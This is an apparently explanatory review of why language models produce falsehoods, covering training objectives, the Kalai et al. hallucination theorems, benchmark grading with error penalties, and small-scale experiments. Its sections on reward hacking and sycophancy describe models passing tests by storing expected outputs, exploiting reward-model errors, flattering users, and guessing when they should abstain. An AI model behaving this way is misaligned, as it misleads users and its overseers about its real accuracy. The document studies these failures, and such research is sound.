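"I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so under this reward any guess that might be right beats abstaining. The effect on calibration follows from the formula for the optimum. For the earlier questions, whose answer is A, B or C in 70, 20 and 10 per cent of cases, a perfectly calibrated reference model gives the answers those same probabilities. Starting from that model, the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ puts 87 per cent on A, 9 on B and 4 on C. At $\beta=0.1$ it puts 99.8 per cent on A, which is still right only 70 per cent of the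 time.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two correct solutions both earn a reward of 1, the exponential factor is the same for both, so training leaves their ratio where the reference model had it. A solution that was nine times as likely as the other stays nine times as likely, however small $\beta$ is. This doesn't hurt accuracy, but it is bad for variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) cites several studies in which models wrote less varied answers after such training.

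### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while failing at what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a programming task with three test cases is meant to reward a working program, but a program that just stores the three expected outputs also passes and gets the same reward of 1. In RLHF, the reward model stands in for human judgement and is wrong about some answers. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model trained against it can learn to exploit those mistakes.

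*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of letting a model move further from its starting point. One was to lower $\beta$, and the other was to keep $\beta$ but occasionally replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, $k$ rounds of replacement are equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $k$. The two methods did get matching scores from the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. Two models can therefore have equal scores even when one is better at what the scores are supposed to measure.

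Sycophancy fits this definition only in part. If the reward model overrates agreement compared with the people whose choices it learned from, a sycophantic model is exploiting an error in the measure, and a better reward model would correct it. If those people really did choose the flattering answer, the reward model is accurate, and improving it wouldn't help, because the answers people approve of aren't always true.

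### After training

When a company puts a model into service, training has stopped and the parameters stay fixed. Only the text in the context window changes. The operator usually starts the conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user may not see. Such instructions can lead a model to abstain where the same parameters would otherwise produce a confident falsehood, but their effect depends on earlier training. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed models to reply "I have no comment" if they were not certain of the answer, the models trained with RLHF tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, and plain GPT-3 was less good at this.

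A search tool also works through the context window. The model writes a query, a separate program runs it, and the system adds the results to the text from which the model predicts its next token. If the model's parameters don't hold an obscure birthday, the model can then get it from a web page, but it can also repeat that page's mistakes.

Context can also make errors worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to invite sycophantic agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This was a larger effect than the choice of rubric had in their training experiment, although the two figures come from different models and set-ups. The messages were synthetic and each model gave a single reply, so the effect could well differ in size in ordinary conversations.

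### What the objectives predict

The table below lists the error expected from each stage. These predictions assume that training reaches the optimum of each objective, and real training stops short of it. Every finished chatbot has also been through all of these stages, so an error does not by itself show which stage caused it. Evidence could count against any of the predictions. If base models were as sycophantic as the chatbots made from them, RLHF could hardly be the main source of sycophancy. If models made up answers about common facts as readily as about rare ones, the account of pretraining would be doubtful. The argument that 0-or-1 rewards encourage guessing would look weak if models abstained just as often after training on those rewards as before.

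| Stage | Data | Quantity optimised | Error one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large corpus | Cross-entropy loss | Plausible falsehoods, above all about rare facts, and common misconceptions repeated |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example dialogues | The same loss | Plausible falsehoods in the confident manner of the demonstrations |
| RLHF | Human comparisons of answers | Learned reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model | Sycophancy, and reward hacking where the reward model is wrong |
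| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks with results a program can check | The checked result, usually with a similar penalty | Guessing instead of abstention, overconfidence, and reward hacking where the check is incomplete |
| Deployment | System prompt, user profile, conversation, search results | None | Mistakes copied from the context, and more agreement with a user whose profile is in view |

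## Mathematical results on why models state falsehoods

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a network's probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. If every statement in the corpus were true, a network that matched those frequencies exactly would state no falsehoods. Neither would a model that only repeats documents from the corpus, or one that answers every prompt with "I don't know". A proof that base models err therefore has to show how a well-trained model differs from these three. Kalai and colleagues gave such a proof in a September 2025 preprint and kept its main steps in the 2026 *Nature* version. They assume a corpus without errors, and they expect higher error rates in practice because real corpora contain mistakes that a model can copy.

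### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The corpus is a sample from a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. Training produces another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and the model's error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to $\mathcal{E}$.

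Now imagine an examiner who tosses a coin. On heads the examiner draws a text from $p$, and on tails the examiner picks one of the errors at random, each with the same chance. A classifier has to decide whether the text is valid. Any language model can do this job with a simple rule, which is to accept a text $x$ if $\hat{p}(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and reject it otherwise, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the share of wrong decisions. Then

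$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of texts that the classifier accepts. Then $\delta=|\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})|$ is the gap between how often the model produces texts in $\mathcal{A}$ and how often they occur in the source of the corpus.

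For example, suppose that the only texts are statements of the form "X was born on date Y", for 100 people and 365 possible dates. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The source mentions each person equally often, and gives each true statement a probability of 0.01. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays but has no information about the other 20, so it spreads each of those people's 0.01 probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/36,500, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects all the statements about these people, including the 20 true ones. Those true statements make up a tenth of the examiner's test (20 per cent of the half that is valid), so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.1. The bound is $0.2-0.003-0$, or about 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

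The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. An error above it has a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model but only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the examiner's test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects, which appear half as often in the test as in the source. The total probability the model puts below the threshold must match the source's total probability for these texts to within $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's share can go to valid texts, since there are no more than $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest goes to errors.

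### Why cross-entropy keeps δ small

A model can escape the bound by making $\delta$ large, and the loss penalises this. Suppose someone multiplies the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor $s$ and rescales everything so that the total is one again. The average loss changes by

$$-\,p(\mathcal{A})\ln s+\ln\bigl(s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})+1-\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})\bigr)$$

At $s=1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small rescaling in the right direction lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This argument assumes the network can approximate the rescaling, which seems a mild condition for a model with billions of parameters.

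In the birthday example, the model could put more of its probability on the 80 birthdays it has learned:

| Probability on learned birthdays | Error rate | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Extra loss per statement, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 19.9 per cent | 0 | 19.7 per cent | 0 |
| 95 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 0.15 | 4.7 per cent | 0.14 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0.20 | None | Infinite |

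The model in the second row generates a quarter as many falsehoods as the model in the first, but its loss is higher because a fifth of the statements in the source are about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. Pretraining would move its parameters back towards those of the first model.

In this theorem, calibration concerns how often a model produces certain texts compared with how often the source contains them. It does not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, although the two comparisons are related. The condition is weak because it involves a single threshold. A model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, since no text gets above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor could estimate $\delta$ for a real model by comparing a sample of its training texts with a sample of its output. In *Nature*, they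 also cite a formal result that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration, and measurements showing related kinds of calibration in base models, including GPT-4's.

### Facts without a pattern

The bound is only informative when $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is large. For spelling, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is close to zero, because a network can learn the difference between "Greetings" and "Greatings" from a modest amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern that a network could learn, and Kalai and colleagues treat them as a special case called arbitrary facts. In this case, each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the answers to other prompts. A training example contains either the correct answer or "I don't know".

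Nobody can say directly how many facts a corpus lacks, but the number of facts that it states just once provides an estimate. Alan Turing found this method, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. The singleton rate, sr, is the same fraction for a corpus. It is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

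$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the answer and "I don't know".

With a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146, which leaves a bound of 0.18 minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information. It rises above zero at roughly 330,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues print the same constants in *Nature*, and the proof in their supplement to that article shows where the 35 comes from. For a failure probability of $\gamma$, the third term is $6\ln(3N/\gamma)/\sqrt{N}$. When $\gamma$ is 0.01, the constant part of the numerator is $6\ln 300$, or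 34.2, which they round up.

The crucial step in the proof is that training can't depend on the answers to prompts that the corpus never answers. One can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn after training ended, so however the classifier judges them, it does no better on average than a coin toss.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound could not be much higher. They describe a learner that memorises every answer in the corpus. On prompts without an answer, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise guesses uniformly. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr}-\mathrm{sr}/(M+1)+13/\sqrt{N}$, where $M$ is the largest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. With the same numbers as before, this is 0.201, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting is between about 18 and 20 per cent.

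Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a case where 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, but the singleton rate in the formula is a share of training examples, not of facts. Suppose that a corpus of 1,000 statements mentions 200 obscure birthdays once each and 40 famous ones 20 times each. Of its 240 facts, 83 per cent appear once, but the singleton rate is 0.20. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each birthday comes up in prompts. The ideal learner makes no mistakes on the singletons themselves, because it has memorised them. It errs on facts that the corpus doesn't contain at all, and the singletons only indicate how common those are.

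The theorem doesn't explain why a real model gets a fact wrong that it saw once, or ten times. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues discuss one such case, invented references, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination. People mention published articles and books repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so the singleton rate for them should be low. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a higher error rate doesn't contradict it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that a small base model held some information about many correct answers but ranked wrong ones higher. A well-calibrated base model whose error rate on arbitrary facts was clearly below the singleton rate would be evidence against the theorem. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up simulations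 that varied the singleton rate have largely agreed with the prediction.

Adding more abstentions to the corpus would not remove the problem, for the same reason as with the contractors' demonstrations. Writers abstain based on what they themselves know, and a calibrated model abstains as often as they do, regardless of the gaps in its own information.

### Errors from a poor model

The same reduction also covers errors that come from the architecture. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove that

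$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

where $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. There is no $\delta$ in this formula, so it applies to uncalibrated models as well.

Their example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so a trigram model cannot tell them apart. Its best misclassification rate is 1/2, and with two options the lower bound on its error rate is also 1/2. A transformer doesn't have this limitation because the whole sentence is in its context window. No amount of data would help the trigram model, whereas the missing birthdays are a problem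 for every architecture. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category as the trigram errors.

The reduction also applies to questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as how to decrypt a coded message. A model that can't break the code can't distinguish right decryptions from wrong ones, so it makes errors if it is calibrated to a source that usually answers such questions correctly.

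### What the theorem does and does not blame

The proof requires only a distribution over texts that fits its source well, so it does not depend on tokens, layers or the order in which a model writes. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues stress this under the heading "Not merely autocomplete". They attribute the errors to the fitting itself, although they add that a particular architecture may introduce more. The same bound would apply to a system that wrote whole paragraphs at once if its developers fitted it to the same text by maximum likelihood.

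The *Nature* version changes the wording but not the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues write that "next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination", and a section heading also attributes hallucination to next-word pretraining. In the methods section, "next-word prediction" means only rewriting a distribution as a chain of word probabilities, which is possible for any distribution. The theorem supports a claim about the pretraining objective. Cross-entropy rewards a match with the corpus, and with a finite corpus of arbitrary facts, a model that matches it well will produce some false statements. The theorem doesn't support the claim that predicting words in sequence causes the errors, though a reader of the abstract alone could easily conclude that.

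The theorem also does not imply that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues title one subsection of the preprint "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never states a falsehood, and the theorem implies only that its $\delta$ must be large, because its output looks nothing like the corpus. In *Nature*, they go further and conclude that a chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense after post-training. It could still have well-calibrated confidence in its individual answers and use that to decide when to abstain.

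### Innovation and the 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in 2024, with neither prompts nor abstentions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate their assumptions and examine how much each contributes. In this framework the facts are whatever statements the source can produce, so a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain, true or not. There are at most $K$ facts, a tiny share of all possible statements. A condition called regular facts requires every statement outside the corpus to be equally likely to be true, given the corpus. With a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the hallucination rate is then at least

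$$p(U)-\mathrm{Mis}-\frac{K(n+1)}{\varepsilon|U|}$$

where $U$ is the set of statements outside the corpus, $p(U)$ is their probability in the source (the missing mass), Mis is the miscalibration, and $n$ is the size of the corpus.

Das and Srivastava point out that this bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large, which could suggest that more data would eventually eliminate hallucination. If unseen statements outnumber facts by a million to one, the last term exceeds one at any confidence level once the corpus has a million statements. At 99 per cent confidence, ten thousand statements are enough. Kalai and Vempala removed the dependence on $n$ by further assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in the source.

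Das and Srivastava remove it without this assumption by looking at a simpler quantity, which they call the innovation rate: the probability that a model gives to statements outside its corpus. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since every statement in the corpus is true by assumption. Conversely, a model that innovates hallucinates with a probability of at least $1-K/|U|$, because with regular facts it has no basis for choosing among unseen statements, and almost all of them are false. At the odds of a million to one, with 99 per cent confidence, at least 99.99 per cent of the probability that a model gives to new statements falls on false ones.

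This result does not require the model to be calibrated. A badly calibrated model also hallucinates, unless it produces nothing new. The database that answers "I don't know" is consistent with this result because it produces nothing new. But the new bounds in terms of missing mass are very weak because they divide the missing mass by $K+1$, which guarantees hardly anything for a world with a million facts.

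The assumption of regular facts also seems unrealistic for much of what people ask chatbots. Even if a corpus doesn't contain "47 + 38 = 85", that statement is far more likely to be true than "47 + 38 = 86", and a model that has learned a procedure for addition can tell them apart. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) observes that under the original assumptions a model could discover almost nothing, because a discovery is a true statement outside the training data. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected number of discoveries per hallucination there lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every frontier statement has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the model makes one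 discovery per hallucination on average, and if the chance is 90 per cent, it makes nine.

They also show that, for a calibrated model, the singleton rate sets an upper bound on the expected rate of discoveries and, under further assumptions, a lower bound. The probability that a model gives to unseen statements is a source of errors where facts are arbitrary, but of new truths where facts follow a pattern. How much of a chatbot's new output is false therefore depends on which kind of question people ask it, which these theorems cannot determine.

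### Validity against breadth

Other results concern what a model must give up to avoid falsehoods. According to Das and Srivastava, Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked in 2024 whether a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, and gets no feedback on errors, can eventually generate new strings that all belong to the language. Older results had shown that such a learner can't in general identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that it can still generate new valid strings, and so innovate without hallucinating. The examples in their setting must therefore provide some information about which unseen strings are valid, which the regular-facts assumption rules out.

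According to Kalai and colleagues, the work of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid strings or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. Cross-entropy is mode-covering, so it favours breadth, while post-training can favour validity over variety.

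Feedback can also reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and others that asks a person, or some other source of correct judgements, whether candidate outputs are valid. It needs a reasonable amount of data but an impractical amount of computation. Pretraining provides no such feedback, because the corpus contains only examples of what people wrote.

### The argument from computability

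Some researchers make a much stronger claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued for this in 2024 using computability theory. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the argument. It lists all possible models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible prompts as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, then defines a "true answer" to each prompt $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ outputs. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one prompt.

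The construction is valid, but it reveals little about chatbots. It defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, whereas a real fact such as a birthday doesn't depend on what any model outputs. It also guarantees only one wrong answer per model, so the error rate could be too small to notice. Mohsin and colleagues claim a stronger result, that each model errs on infinitely many prompts, but their printed proof doesn't establish it. It assigns prompt number $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so each model again gets only one prompt. Assigning infinitely many prompts to each model would repair the proof.

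Their other argument uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, a table of correct answers for those programs, combined with the model's answers for the rest, would solve the halting problem. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. This argument is correct, but it applies only to a model that always outputs "yes" or "no". A model that abstains on programs it can't analyse is incomplete without stating anything false. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal and describe it as incompleteness, but their theorem excludes it by definition.

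The statistical theorems are more useful than the computability ones because they show which facts models are likely to get wrong and roughly how often. They also allow for a model to avoid these errors by abstaining. Whether it does so depends on what developers do after pretraining.

### Grading that favours guessing

Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong favour guessing over abstaining, just as 0-or-1 rewards do in training. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The same holds for a chatbot with a search tool whenever the search leaves the answer uncertain.

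Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so they may reject a method that makes a model abstain more because it lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

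Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 63.2 per cent. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made almost four times as many errors. If one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per cent and GPT-5-mini −5 per cent.

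The proof shows what a score rewards. The claim that benchmarks have made chatbots hallucinate more is about how companies make decisions, and neither version of the paper measures this. The SimpleQA example is some evidence against a strong form of the claim, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they could penalise errors in training without waiting for leaderboards to change, although they might then look worse in public comparisons.

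### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A benchmark would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected score of an answer is

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

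which is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the target of 0.75, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.) For a question that a model would answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, answering is worth 0.4 points at a target of 0.5 and −0.2 at 0.75, so the model should answer in one case and abstain in the other.

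Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the prompt and applied in established benchmarks, instead of in special hallucination tests that few people look at. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas hiding the penalty implicitly favours models with a certain level of caution.

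For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four models in February 2026. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
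|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (first column) but helped every model when the rules were stated. The second column is not quite a fair comparison, because when there is no penalty, the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so it isn't surprising that the score no longer drops.

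Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with no change to the models' parameters. Some of their wrong answers were therefore guesses that an instruction could prevent. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check even with the instruction, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

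One objection is that a fixed penalty is arbitrary, since expanding an acronym wrongly does less harm than giving the wrong load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues reply that penalties based on real harm would differ for every question and every group of users, and developers would never agree on them. With a stated threshold, the grading is at least objective. They concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

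A more serious limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature*, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess when a question has none. Tests without stated rules are closer to ordinary use. With suitable penalties, they could also measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be.

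## Experiments that change the training objective or data

The theorems describe models at or near the minimum of their loss. They don't show whether training gets a model that close, or which errors it learns during training. Finished chatbots are hard to use for studying these questions, because nobody outside the company can retrain one with a single thing changed. With small models, researchers can train two copies from random parameters, changing only the objective or only how often each fact appears in the text. A consistent difference in errors must then come from that change.

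The drawback of these experiments is their small scale. One of the models below has 44 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in gpt-oss-120b, and was trained entirely on invented biographies. An effect found in a model this small may disappear in a larger model or with more varied text. Such experiments can show that something can cause an error, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of a chatbot's errors it causes.

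### Errors that build up

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, examine a popular criticism of GPT models that they trace to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others. The argument is that if a model gets each token wrong with probability $\epsilon$ when the text before it is correct, it writes $n$ tokens without a mistake with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. At an error rate of 1 per cent, about 13 per cent of 200-token answers would be free of mistakes, compared with about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens.

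This calculation depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that each question has only one correct answer, token for token, although most have many acceptable ones. The second is that errors are independent. A model could also average a 1 per cent error rate by getting every fifth token wrong in 5 per cent of its answers and making no mistakes in the other 95 per cent. The third is that errors are never corrected. If a model later corrects nine out of ten errors, the effective rate is 0.1 per cent, and 82 per cent of 200-token answers end up right. A GPT can write a correction in its chain of thought, or a separate program can check each step and make it try again.

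Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared two averages for 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The first is the model's log loss, or cross-entropy loss, on human text. The second is its entropy, which is the same loss on text the model writes. If a model's own text stayed as predictable to it as human text, the two averages would stay close however long it wrote.

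Cao and colleagues had the models continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own text, the entropy kept rising, which is associated with increasingly incoherent writing. Larger models did only slightly better on prose, where the gap between average entropy and average loss scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05. At that rate, a model ten times as large would still have 89 per cent of the gap. For programs the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size would halve the gap.

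They explain the difference with a toy model that derails whenever it draws a token it saw only once in training. The chance of derailing is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens and $\alpha$ measures how steeply frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. In prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data barely lowers the chance, because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare tokens. In the programs, $\alpha$ was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The agreement is encouraging, although it rests on three datasets, and developers haven't published the training data for three of the four model families.

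Chatbots can write long, coherent answers all the same. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy, in the largest models to below the log loss, and that a lower temperature also reduced it. Both raised the loss on human text, which means that the models covered less of what people write. (They prove that this trade-off isn't inevitable. A procedure that steers away from tokens with high-entropy continuations could avoid it in principle, but it would be impractical to run.)

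Base models therefore do become unstable over long outputs, but rising entropy is not the same as a rising share of false statements. Accumulated errors also cannot explain an invented birthday, because that error comes within the first few tokens of the answer.

### A path-finding task

The argument about accumulation assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, whose small errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task where training fails to produce one. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central node. The model has to find the path that leads to a given end point.

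Here is a small example with two paths. One runs from 12 through 5 and 31 to 8, and the other from 12 through 40 and 3 to 27. The network receives the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

5→31, 40→3, 12→5, 3→27, 12→40, 31→8; start 12, goal 27

The correct answer is 12, 40, 3, 27. It is easy to find by working backwards from 27, because only one link leads into each of 27, 3 and 40.

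Under teacher forcing, the network predicts 3 from the links and the beginning of the correct answer, "12, 40". It only needs to find the link that starts with 40 and copy the number at the other end. It can find 27 after 3 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the first step, since two links leave 12.

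Once the network has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later nodes is almost zero, so they provide little further training signal. To lower the loss on the first step, it would have to carry out the whole chain of backward lookups internally. Getting part of the chain right doesn't help, because one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of the 10,000 combinations would lower the loss, so training by small changes would have no partial improvements to follow. The network therefore chooses a branch at random, with a loss of 0.69 nats on that step.

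Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on a small transformer trained from scratch (GPT-Mini), a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node numbers drawn from 100 values, and tested it on new graphs of that shape. All three models found the right path about half the time when there were two paths and about a fifth of the time when there were five.

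Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, also fails, so attention can't be the cause. It trains on the same partial answers as the other models and can learn the same lookup.

Further tests support this account. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models followed that branch to its end in at least 95 per cent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 paths, where the models had trouble fitting even the training examples. When given the correct first step, GPT-Mini completed paths of up to 40 nodes almost without error, so accumulated errors contributed little to the failures. GPT-2 Large still performed at chance when trained to predict only the first step. That step is hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut hurts learning by removing the help that the later nodes could have given.

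This failure differs in kind from the invented birthday. The cross-entropy objective favours the correct answer here, because a model with the right procedure would have zero loss on new graphs. But teacher forcing makes it hard for training to find the parameters that produce that answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan add that no program that checks the trained model's output could correct its failures. That seems too strong for their own task. With two branches, a model that guesses would succeed after two attempts on average if a program rejected every path ending at the wrong node. The claim is more convincing for problems where the first step has thousands of options or where results are hard to check.

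### Looking further ahead

If the revealed answer causes the problem, hiding it should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the network's input with identical dummy tokens, a method they call teacherless training. The network then had to predict the entire path from the links, the start and the goal. In a separate experiment, they kept ordinary next-token training but wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the start. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that the models solved completely.

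| Graph | Chance | Mamba, ordinary training | GPT-2 Large, ordinary training | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

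Teacherless training either worked very well or did not work at all. GPT-Mini learned only the simplest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the last steps of the path first and the first step last, so it had apparently found the backward solution without being trained on reversed paths. Reversing the path worked for nearly every model and graph. The objective was still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the improvement came from changing which part of the answer came first.

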